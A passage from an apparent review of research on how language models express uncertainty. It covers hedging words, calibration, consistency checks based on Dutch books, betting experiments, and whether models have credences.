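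Context also affects how people interpret hedging phrases. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common than when it was rare. They also took it to mean a higher probability when the consequences were severe, even for equally common events. Readers may therefore assign a higher probability to "a chance of a banking crisis" than to "a chance of a dull quarter", even if the writer had the same number in mind for both.

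Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected five ratings for each of 10,000 hedged sentences, on a scale from 0 to 100. To remove careless answers, they kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average that their most careful workers gave for that level of confidence. About a quarter of the ratings remained, and only 1,622 sentences had three or more left. Carelessness explains part of this loss, but honest readers also differ, and the researchers accept both 30% and 70% as reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

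This disagreement has a price that the Brier score can express. Let $\mu$ be the average probability that readers take from a sentence and $v$ the variance of their readings. If each reader acts on his or her own reading, their average score is

$$(\mu-y)^2+v$$

If half the readers take "I believe" as 30% and half as 70%, the average is 50% and the variance is 0.04. The readers' average score is then 0.29 whether or not the claim is true, compared with 0.25 if the writer had written "50%".

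*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that language models rank probability words in much the same order as people do but assign them inflated probabilities, and that using a larger model or asking for an explanation does not reliably correct this. So a second model used to convert the first model's hedges into probabilities may add its own error.

### Confident wording on factual questions

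Most experiments on models' hedging use factual questions with known answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and versions of LLaMA 2. With a standard prompt, at most 5% of the answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt. The researchers then used dozens of other prompts, most of which asked for such expressions. Across these, 20% of answers had confident wording such as "I'm certain" and 14% had hedges.

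The confident answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. Confidently worded answers were therefore more likely to be right, but "I'm certain" was badly calibrated if a reader took it to mean close to 100%.

In a second experiment, 25 people saw hard questions about capital cities with only the beginning of an AI's answer to each, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on nearly 90% of the answers that were worded confidently and nearly 90% of those stated plainly, but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. Leaving out a hedge therefore had about the same effect as claiming certainty.

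Other participants played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether the AI had been right. In the first 20 rounds, one group saw five confident wrong answers and another saw five hedged right answers. In the last 30 rounds, where the wording always matched the facts, the first group made the right choice 86% of the time and the second 98%. The groups were small, and the researchers removed the worst-performing fifth of participants, but the difference suggests that early overconfidence damages trust in all of a system's wording, including its justified hedges.

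In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) compared a model's wording with how consistent its answers were, instead of with the truth. They asked the model a question, then sampled 20 more answers to it. If 12 of the 20 agreed that someone was born in 1961 and 8 contradicted it, the model's confidence in 1961 counted as 0.6. Another model rated how decisive the original wording sounded, and a flat "He was born in 1961" counted as 1. The answer's score was 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence, which here is 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. The final measure gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that never hedges gets 0.5.

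Without special instructions, the GPT and Gemini models in the study never hedged and scored 0.52 to 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of two question sets. Even that score may overstate how well the model's wording matched its confidence. A model that worded every answer as a coin toss would differ from its actual confidence by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, even though its wording would reveal nothing about its confidence. The plots of wording against confidence are more informative and show only a weak correlation for two of the best combinations of model and prompt.

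### Whether "perhaps" keeps its meaning

If a model uses "perhaps" differently from people but does so consistently, a reader could still learn how much confidence the word signals. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models and 11 datasets. They estimated confidence from repeated answers, much as Yona and colleagues did, and averaged it over all the sentences in which a model used a given hedge. If GPT-5 wrote "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average for its "I think" would be 0.8.

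Within one dataset, these averages predicted GPT-5's confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 0.11. On another dataset, the same averages had a typical error of 0.26. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, partly because its hedges barely differed from one another. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their values was only 8% of the average.

The order of the hedges seemed more stable, but largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the rankings from different datasets had a correlation of 0.88 with those sentences and 0.27 without them. Whether the model hedged was therefore a more dependable signal than which hedge it chose. It would be unwise to assume that a model's "probably" means the same thing for elections as it does for trivia.

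Tao and colleagues found more encouraging results when they compared models' hedges with whether their answers were correct. They trained a small program on human ratings to convert a hedged sentence into a number, then tested models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The table compares the hedges models used unprompted, the hedges they used when told to hedge if uncertain, and the numbers they gave when asked.

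| Model | ECE, unprompted | ECE, told to hedge | ECE, number | AUC, unprompted | AUC, told to hedge | AUC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

One extra instruction made Claude's hedges far more informative than its numbers but had almost no effect on GPT-5's. Unprompted hedges, which are what most users see, were poor throughout. The AUC counts a refusal as zero confidence, so some of the discrimination comes from refusals rather than word choice. In a separate comparison, GPT-5's hedges improved when it was allowed to reason more.

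These results carry over to forecasts only in part. A well-informed person can be nearly certain about most facts, but even the best forecaster often has to say 60%. Forecasts therefore rely much more on hedges for middling probabilities, which are the hardest to tell apart. Readers probably take an unhedged forecast such as "there will be no recession" as a sign of certainty, as they do with unhedged answers about capital cities. But none of these experiments measured how informative the hedges in real forecasts are by scoring them against outcomes.

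### The same question in another language

Hedges seem to express more than credence, since translating a question can change them a lot. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave GPT-4o and two Llama models the same 7,494 factual questions in five languages. Weak expressions such as "I think" made up about 4% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence in English and 59% in Japanese. Its accuracy was 81% in English and 77% in Japanese, a difference too small to explain the change in wording.

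The model was largely following Japanese convention, in which speakers routinely hedge. The prompts contributed too, because their examples used phrases that speakers of each language had written. In Mandarin, 80% of GPT-4o's expressions were strong, and 18% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 11% in English. For Llama 3.1 8B, confident wording in English was almost no guide to accuracy, since those answers were wrong 38% of the time and its error rate on all the questions was 41%.

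The researchers then asked bilingual people whether they would rely on answers in each of their languages. The same people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, which suggests that they gave hedges less weight in Japanese because they expected them. They also relied on confidently worded answers more in Japanese, 79% of the time, compared with an English average of 66% across all the bilingual groups. A forecast can therefore seem more or less likely after translation, even if the translator translates every word correctly.

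### Putting a known probability into words

In all these experiments, researchers had to estimate the model's confidence. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, avoided this by supplying the probability. They gave nine models a list of 100 simulated estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12 for the chance of a catastrophic flood next year. The models then chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. Some of the subjects were future events, but the study used no real forecasts or outcomes.

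GPT-5.4 did very well on likelihood. It chose the same phrase every time it saw the same input and scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure of whether stronger phrases went with higher probabilities. The researchers call this measure calibration, but it depends on order, so it is closer to discrimination. In a separate check against experts' ranges for each phrase, GPT-5.4 was off by an average of 8 percentage points, while most of the other models, many of them small, were off by 24 to 41.

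All nine models did badly at describing how certain the estimate was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and every model kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". Stating the key figures in the prompt didn't help.

The test may be too harsh here because it penalizes models for leaving phrases unused. Even in the least certain simulations, the standard deviation of the estimates was no more than about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would have been a strange description. A version that used the variance of the estimates raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. This matters for the recession sentence because "much remains uncertain" seems to describe the evidence, which models put into words least reliably.

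The likelihood result suggests that the best models can match words to probabilities. GPT-5.4, for example, can describe a 15% chance as "very unlikely" or "unlikely" when given the number. If it writes "possible" in its own forecast, it may have no stable estimate to express, or its training may have favored vaguer wording. An inability to choose the right word for a probability is an unlikely reason.

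### Where the habits come from

Developers commonly train models on human preferences. Raters pick the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues found that before this training, GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 models hedged more than they expressed certainty, and that after it they expressed certainty more than they hedged.

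They then tested one public reward model on answers that differed only in their opening phrase. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. This supports the idea that preference training discourages hedging, but the effect was much smaller in the raters' own choices, where hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so the raters disliked hedges but did not prefer confident phrases. Some may have rejected hedged answers simply because those answers were worse.

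Imitation of human writing is another possible cause. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto added phrases such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's" to trivia prompts for GPT-3. The model averaged 47% accuracy after the uncertain phrases and 40% after the certain ones. In a popular training dataset, the researchers found that uncertain phrases tend to occur in the answers on question-and-answer websites, while certain phrases tend to occur in the questions. An uncertain phrase may therefore have steered the model towards text that resembles an answer. This evidence is only correlational, but it shows how a hedge could come from patterns in human writing without reflecting any doubt in the model.

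Training models to be cautious on sensitive subjects would have the opposite effect and add hedges, but the evidence for this is weaker. Halawi and colleagues suspected it in their own system but did not test for it. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues suggest that learned restraint could explain some cautious wording about floods and cancer. They cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to put a probability into words when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. However, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' own results for high-stakes subjects did not differ consistently from those for restaurants and gambling. A direct test would compare the same model's forecasts before and after safety training, on both sensitive and harmless subjects.

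### Training hedges to follow a probability

If training created these habits, further training might correct them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches a model's confidence to hedging words, using a meta-analysis of how people read 35 common expressions.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in a similar way. For each of 200 questions, they sampled ten answers, measured how closely the answers agreed in meaning, and converted that agreement into one of five confidence levels. They then trained the model on answers that larger models had worded to match that level. On a set of ordinary search questions, the AUC of its unprompted hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On SimpleQA, the AUC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58 and the ECE stayed very high, falling from 0.78 to 0.76. Without this training, the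 model did better than that on SimpleQA when the researchers told it to hedge.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrite a model's answers without changing the model. They represent each hedge as a distribution of the probabilities readers might infer from it, which separates a phrase that everyone reads as about 60% from one that some read as 30% and others as 90%. Their program estimates the confidence behind an answer, corrects the estimate with a formula fitted on questions with known answers, finds hedges whose distributions match the corrected value, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. On new questions from the same datasets, this reduced the average ECE by 38% to 59%, depending on the dataset and the source of the confidence estimate. Three small language models served as the readers. The researchers checked them against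 human ratings collected by Tao and colleagues, which cover only sentences on which people largely agreed.

The study also introduces a measure of surprise, which is harder to interpret. It penalizes a misleading hedge more when readers agree on what the hedge means. If they agree closely and take the hedge to mean a probability of $\mu$, the penalty is approximately $(1-\mu)/2\mu$ when the claim is true and $\mu/2(1-\mu)$ when it is false. A writer with a credence of 80% expects a penalty of 0.50 for wording that readers take as 80%, but only 0.40 for wording that they take as 67%. The measure is therefore not proper, because it rewards writers for hedging more than their credence justifies. This makes the ECE safer evidence that the rewriting works.

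Changing how a model words its confidence doesn't correct a poorly calibrated probability. Qwen3-8B's training target was the agreement between sampled answers, which had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.49 on SimpleQA, so hedges that matched it perfectly would still have misled readers. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the original confidence estimate limits their method.

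For forecasts, agreement between a model's answers may not measure how likely the model thinks an event is. A model that gives a recession a 20% chance could answer "no" all ten times if asked for its best guess. Training based on agreement would then teach it to write that there will certainly be no recession. A suitable target would be the probability of the event, whether the model states it or researchers extract it by other means. Researchers would first have to score that probability on resolved questions, and could then print the number next to the hedge.

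### What to ask for instead

A reader who gets the recession sentence should ask for a probability on a question with settlement rules, such as whether the US government's first estimates will show GDP falling in two consecutive quarters of 2027. For a quantity, such as next year's inflation rate, the reader can ask for an 80% interval.

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it, so the reader needs to ask separately what a 15% forecast of recession is based on and what news would change it. An answer such as "15%, because recessions have started in about that share of years, and 40% if employment falls for two months" is far more useful than "much remains uncertain". If the system can search, the reader can also ask whether the figure comes from a prediction market or a published survey.

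The model may produce all of this as fluently as it produced the hedge, so the last thing to ask for is a record of its earlier forecasts, which has to come from whoever runs or tests the system. The record covers forecasts made before the outcomes were known and shows how often the events the model put at about 15% happened.

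## Whether stated probabilities are consistent and guide bets

Researchers need time to build a record of a model's forecasts, and they can't yet build one for events decades away, but they can already check whether its probabilities are consistent. This check draws on the work of the British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who in the 1920s and 1930s proposed measuring people's credences by the bets they would accept. Someone with a credence of 60% in a party's victory should pay up to 60 cents for a contract that pays one dollar if the party wins. Credences measured this way should obey the laws of probability, because someone whose credences break them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

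### A pair of bets that always loses

Suppose a model gives a party a 60% chance of winning an election and, when asked separately, a 55% chance of losing it. If the model treats these numbers as fair prices, it will buy a one-dollar contract on each outcome.

| Bet | If the party wins | If the party loses |
|---|---|---|
| Contract on winning, bought for 60 cents | +40 cents | −60 cents |
| Contract on losing, bought for 55 cents | −55 cents | +45 cents |
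| Total | −15 cents | −15 cents |

Suppose a model's probabilities that an event will and won't happen added up to less than 100%, such as 60% and 30%. A bookmaker would buy a contract from the model on each outcome, spend 90 cents in total, and collect a dollar from whichever contract pays out.

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is consistent (fits some probability distribution) exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use this theorem in *Dutch Books for Language Models* to measure inconsistency as the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar of total stakes. In the election example, two contracts that pay 50 cents each would guarantee the bookmaker 7.5 cents. This figure also measures how far the model is from consistency, since moving each answer by 7.5 points, to 52.5% and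 47.5%, would make them add up to 100%.

Forecasts can be consistent but inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

### Ten checks on the models of 2024

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built an automatic test of whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent. Their program takes a forecasting question, has GPT-4o write logically related ones, and asks the forecaster each one separately. They ran ten checks on eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The questions came from forecasting platforms and news articles.

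The table shows five of the checks. The violation rates are for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on the platform questions. The last two columns give the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across forecasters, so a positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Rule | o1-mini's violations | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
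|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "A" and "not A" add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording A doesn't change its probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and no likelier than their sum | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
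| All ten combined | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The size of a violation is again a guaranteed profit, but against a market maker whose prices follow the logarithmic score. If the forecaster gives $p$ to an event and $q$ to its opposite, the profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

Answers of 60% and 55% score 0.023 on this measure. Paleka and colleagues counted a score of 0.01 or more as a violation, which is about the score for 50% and 60%. The measure is stricter near 0 and 100%. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they score 0.057, because the 89% answer implies an 11% chance of the opposite outcome, and an 11% risk is very different from a 1% risk.

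The correlations are weak evidence because better models tend to do better at everything. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The ten checks combined correlated only slightly more strongly, while a second, more statistical measure of inconsistency reached 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional check looks most useful, but it was the best of ten tested on a small set of related forecasters.

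Paleka and colleagues had a program adjust GPT-4o mini's answers until a bookmaker could no longer profit from them. This made the answers more consistent on the checks the program used, but it didn't reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

In the election example, moving the answers from 60% and 55% to 52.5% and 47.5% reduces the total squared error on the two questions by 0.011, whoever wins. But if the party wins, the squared error on the question the user asked, whether the party would win, rises from 0.16 to 0.23.

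### Newer models, asked separately and together

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, most of them released in 2026, on share prices. Each model saw a share's last 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 events on the next day, each in a separate conversation. In one particularly inconsistent case, the answers were 40.0% for a small fall, 38.3% for a small rise and 81.7% for one or the other, although the first two add up to only 78.3%.

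The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Several of the models may have learned the outcomes in training, so the Brier scores should be treated with some caution.

Adding a note that the requester's phone battery was at 70% made even GPT-OSS-120B's answers significantly less consistent. The most disruptive notes, such as one expressing optimism about the share, increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Inconsistency can also be measured in forecasts whose outcomes aren't known yet. Moving the target day two, five or ten years into the future raised the profit to between 0.7 and 0.8 cents.

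Asking for all 14 probabilities in one prompt removed nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency. This may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports excellent consistency for most of its models, since it compares a model's probabilities for the possible outcomes of a single event. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats consistency within one chat as the weaker test. A model that can see its other answers can use arithmetic to make them add up, which shows that it knows the rules of probability but not that it had a settled credence beforehand.

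Even a forecasting system with search can give very inconsistent probabilities when it answers related questions separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with news search on ForecastBench questions and on related questions that another model had written. Its probabilities for a question and its opposite were typically inconsistent by about 22 percentage points (an average squared error of 0.047). For sets of three or more alternatives, exactly one of which had to happen, the typical inconsistency was about 47 points.

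Yuan and colleagues then trained a small model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. This reduced the error on opposite questions by 89% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. Forcing the probabilities to add up improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, and the trained model did about as poorly when it couldn't see the reasoning. The reasoning apparently helps the model tell which of two conflicting forecasts has better support.

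Training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts may also make its probabilities more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an earlier paper by Andrews, cites work in which such training reduced violations of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks.

### Betting against a stated probability

The bets so far are hypothetical, because a researcher calculates them from the model's answers. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small open models, to choose bets themselves.

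The researchers used 366 Metaculus questions that opened after every model's training cutoff. They measured each model's belief in two ways. First, they had the model write a probability between 0 and 1. Second, they had it answer "T" or "F" and compared the probabilities it gave to the two letters.

In a separate prompt, the model saw the Metaculus crowd's probability, described as a market price, and had to bet part of $100. For example, the crowd gave a 45.4% chance that OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. A model that believes 55.4% should bet on "yes". If its goal is the highest expected winnings, it should bet everything. If its goal is the highest expected logarithm of its wealth, it should bet

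$$\frac{0.554-0.454}{1-0.454}=18.3\%$$

of its money. The researchers tested both goals.

No model bet on the side its own probability favored more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more than half the time. The stronger models, GPT-4o and both Gemini models, bet perfectly on a fair coin at unfair odds, so a failure to understand betting can't explain their inconsistency. The choices also weren't random, since the sides each model chose under the two goals had a correlation of about 85–90%.

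However, the models saw the crowd's probability only when they bet, and a sensible forecaster would take it into account. Moving partway towards the crowd would make the bets smaller but wouldn't reverse them, since a model that moves from 70% to 55% should still buy at 45%. A model that adopted the crowd's probability completely would have no reason to prefer either side, but the prompt required a bet, so about half of its bets would go against its original probability.

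The paper also gives conflicting accounts of what the models were told about the price. Its main text says the prompt described the market as fair, which would give a model little reason to favor its own estimate over the price, but the example prompt in the appendix describes the market as inefficient. A cleaner test would show the models the same price before both the forecast and the bet.

Pal and colleagues also report that better-calibrated models tended to bet against their beliefs more often. This holds only for beliefs measured from "T" and "F", where the rank correlations between calibration and consistent betting were −0.46 and −0.25, compared with 0.25 and 0.11 for written probabilities. With only seven models, a correlation of −0.46 could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.3). The results do support the weaker claim that good calibration doesn't guarantee matching bets.

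### New evidence and user challenges

Credences should also change in the right way when new evidence arrives. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of diabetes, and a certain blood result occurs in 60% of similar patients with diabetes and 20% of those without. Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

$$\frac{0.6\times0.3}{0.6\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}=56\%$$

Pal and colleagues applied this rule to 767 medical records. They showed each model some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, to calculate what the second answer should have been. The typical gap between the actual and calculated answers was 24 points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted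 the diagnosis less accurately than the first.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the models often refused to write a probability, so the researchers had to use the "T" and "F" method. A model that gives diabetes a 30% chance could answer "F" nearly every time, which would put the probability of "T" close to zero.

In another experiment, the researchers challenged the models' answers to questions about facts, science, mathematics and computer code, for example by saying they were incorrect. A consistent model should defend its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1 for this consistency, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44.

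The result could reverse depending on how confidence was measured. On hard factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 when the researchers took its confidence from the letter probabilities, meaning it was most likely to change the answers it was most confident in. It scored 0.64 when they measured confidence by how often it repeated an answer. At least one of these measures must be a poor guide to what determines whether Llama changes its answer.

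### Conditional forecasts and causal claims

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a certain party wins the election. A bet on this forecast is refunded if the party loses. Conditional forecasts must also be consistent with the forecaster's other probabilities. If the party has a 60% chance of winning, and a crash has a 20% chance if it wins, the chance of both must be 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%.

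People often want conditional forecasts to help them choose a policy or candidate, but even a correct conditional forecast can mislead them. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a weak economy that makes voters turn to the opposition and then stays weak after the election. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before the election, and the winner doesn't affect it.

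| Economy before the election | Opposition wins | Weak economy a year later, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 70% |
| Strong | 40% | 20% |

The economy will then be weak a year later in 53% of the cases where the opposition wins and 33% of those where it loses. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but the 20-point difference is not evidence about the effects of the opposition's policies.

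A forecaster can remove this distortion by also conditioning on the state of the economy before the election. The chance of a weak economy is then 70% or 20%, depending on that earlier state, whoever wins. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI systems could do this for many factors at once, although ten yes/no factors produce 1,024 combinations. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out an important common cause.

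The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025. Astral Codex Ten, whose author spoke to researchers there, reports that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed to misunderstand what a conditional was, but it gives no figures. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

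Causal forecasts are even harder to score, because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on from there many times. This should let them test directly whether an AI system can distinguish what usually follows an event from what the event causes.

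### Whether there is a credence to measure

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) question whether models have confidence that can be measured, as studies of it often assume.

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers write that a model is 75% confident, they usually mean it literally. One of their reasons is that researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, not just a probability for the next fragment of text. Another is that many researchers say they want models to report their own uncertainty honestly, rather than only produce useful numbers. These researchers also recognize that a model could be well calibrated by imitating a calibrated person.

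The next premise concerns what a credence is. On a behaviourist view, common in economics, credences summarize an agent's choices, much as in the betting account. On a mentalist view, they are real internal states that help cause those choices. Keeling and Street think researchers mean credences in the mentalist sense, because the researchers base their claims on reported confidence and repeated answers rather than consistent choices, and hope to learn how the model works.

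If statements about a model's confidence are meant literally, they can be true only if the model has degrees of confidence, or credences. Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that models have them. Credences might explain some of what models can do, but so might statistical patterns in language. Experiments suggest that models' internal activations contain information about which statements are true, but this doesn't establish that the activations represent degrees of confidence.

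Even if models have credences, the usual methods may not reveal them. A written probability is partly random, because the program samples each fragment of text from the model's probabilities. Asking many times reduces this problem, but the spread of answers depends on the user's settings, such as the temperature, which controls how strongly the program favors likely fragments. A model that answers "yes" 75% of the time at a temperature of 1 would do so 90% of the time at 0.5 and 63% at 2. A temperature of 1, the usual value in training, is a reasonable choice, but Keeling and Street argue that nobody has explained why the answers should reveal a credence even at that setting.

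A different problem with the next-fragment probabilities is that they apply to words rather than claims. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same thing, so a researcher can add their probabilities. But it is not obvious how to combine a 70% probability of the word "yes" with a 12% probability of the word "probably". The result also changes with the wording of the question. Keeling and Street conclude that statements about models' confidence may be generally false, even if models have degrees of belief.

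The consistency tests strengthen this sceptical case. A degree of belief is about a claim, so neither rewording the question nor adding an irrelevant remark about a phone battery should change it. Yet o1-mini failed more than half of the paraphrase checks.

The natural reply is that people are inconsistent too, so if inconsistency ruled out credences, people wouldn't have any. Keeling and Street accept that a person with a credence of 95% might report a slightly different number each time, and Andrews and Sarkar note that inconsistent probability judgments are well documented in humans.

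This reply rebuts a demand for perfect consistency, but it doesn't show that models resemble people in the relevant way. If a model had a stable credence and reported it with random errors, averaging many answers should remove most of the inconsistency. Yuan and colleagues found that averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 reduced violations by only about half. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time and was still inconsistent across related questions. The remaining inconsistency must come from something systematic, such as the way a question is framed.

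A model that gives inconsistent probabilities can still be well calibrated on most benchmarks, because they ask each question in only one form. For example, its forecasts of whether parties will win could be calibrated even if it would also give a 55% chance of losing to each party it gives a 60% chance of winning. Someone who only wants useful numbers can rely on such a model for questions in the tested form, but not for decisions that combine several of its answers.

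For a behaviourist, the inconsistency matters more than the calibration, because on this view a model has no precise credences if no single set of probabilities fits its choices, however accurate its answers are. But the models in Pal and colleagues' study mostly chose the same side under both betting goals. If their bets were consistent more generally, a behaviourist would infer the models' credences from their bets and treat the stated probabilities as poor reports of them.

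A mentalist, who takes beliefs to be internal states, can't tell from answers or bets alone whether a model has credences. The mentalist would have to find an internal state that stays the same when the wording changes and that alters both the stated probability and the bet when researchers alter it. Inconsistent answers could come from a real credence that the prompt distorts, or from a model that has no underlying credence and computes a new number for each prompt. Calibration doesn't distinguish the two either, since a newly computed number can be as accurate as a stored one.

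## Training, internal probes and recalibration

If a language model has a credence that differs from the probability it states, its activations, the lists of numbers it computes before writing each word, should contain some trace of that credence. Researchers look for this trace with a probe, a small classifier they train to predict something from the activations alone, such as whether the model's answer will be right. Someone who only wants more accurate probabilities can ignore the activations and correct the stated probability with a formula.

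### Four ways to get a probability

Suppose a researcher wants a model's probability that a governing coalition will collapse before June. She can ask for a number, and the model might write "25%". She can ask a yes-or-no question and read the probability the model assigns to the word "yes", which might be 3%. If she collects 20 separate answers and one is "yes", the estimate is 5%. A probe might give 31%.

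These numbers can differ because they measure different things. The stated number is text, and it depends on how people write about such events and on what training rewarded. The probability of "yes" is the chance that the model's next word is "yes". The count shows how much the answers vary across random samples. The probe's number is roughly the share of past cases with similar activations in which the event happened, so it is the only one fitted directly to outcomes.

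If a model answers without reasoning first, the probability it assigns to an answer should match how often it gives that answer over repeated runs, because the program samples answers from those probabilities. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, made a forecasting model answer this way and found a correlation of 0.98 between the two measures. They can differ when the model reasons first, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it has just written. For example, a model asked whether a coalition will collapse is almost certain to answer "no" once it has written three paragraphs on why the coalition will survive.

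*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on 1,614 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The models reasoned before they answered "yes" or "no".

| Model and method | Brier score | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, stated number | 0.157 | 0.655 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, average of ten stated numbers | 0.151 | 0.669 | 0.099 |
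| Llama 3.3 70B, probability of "yes" | 0.265 | 0.656 | 0.265 |
| Qwen3-32B, stated number | 0.158 | 0.661 | 0.111 |
| Qwen3-32B, average of ten stated numbers | 0.143 | 0.700 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-32B, probability of "yes" | 0.232 | 0.664 | 0.230 |

The probability of "yes" discriminates about as well as the stated number but is much worse calibrated. Llama's Brier score and ECE are both 0.265, close to the 27.4% of questions it got wrong. Both measures equal the share of wrong answers when a forecaster only ever says 0% or 100%, so Llama's probability of "yes" had come to convey little more than its yes-or-no answer.

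Counting how often a model repeats an answer has a weakness that Keeling and Street pointed out, which is that the result depends on the temperature setting. Sarfati and colleagues asked Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting, the same 296 questions at ten temperatures. The share of its answers that matched its most common one fell from 66% at the lowest temperature to 30% at the highest. Its stated confidence stayed near 50%, and its accuracy stayed near 37% at all but the highest temperatures. The share of matching answers would therefore equal the accuracy at some temperature in between, but only by coincidence.

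### Calibrated about words, not about the world

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 tested calibration on multiple-choice exam questions, using the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. The pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text, was well calibrated. The post-trained model, which OpenAI had trained further to be a useful assistant, was less well calibrated.

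Pretraining uses the logarithmic score to grade a model's prediction of each next token. That score is strictly proper, so training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. Published answers to exam questions are mostly right, so for these questions those frequencies are close to the truth.

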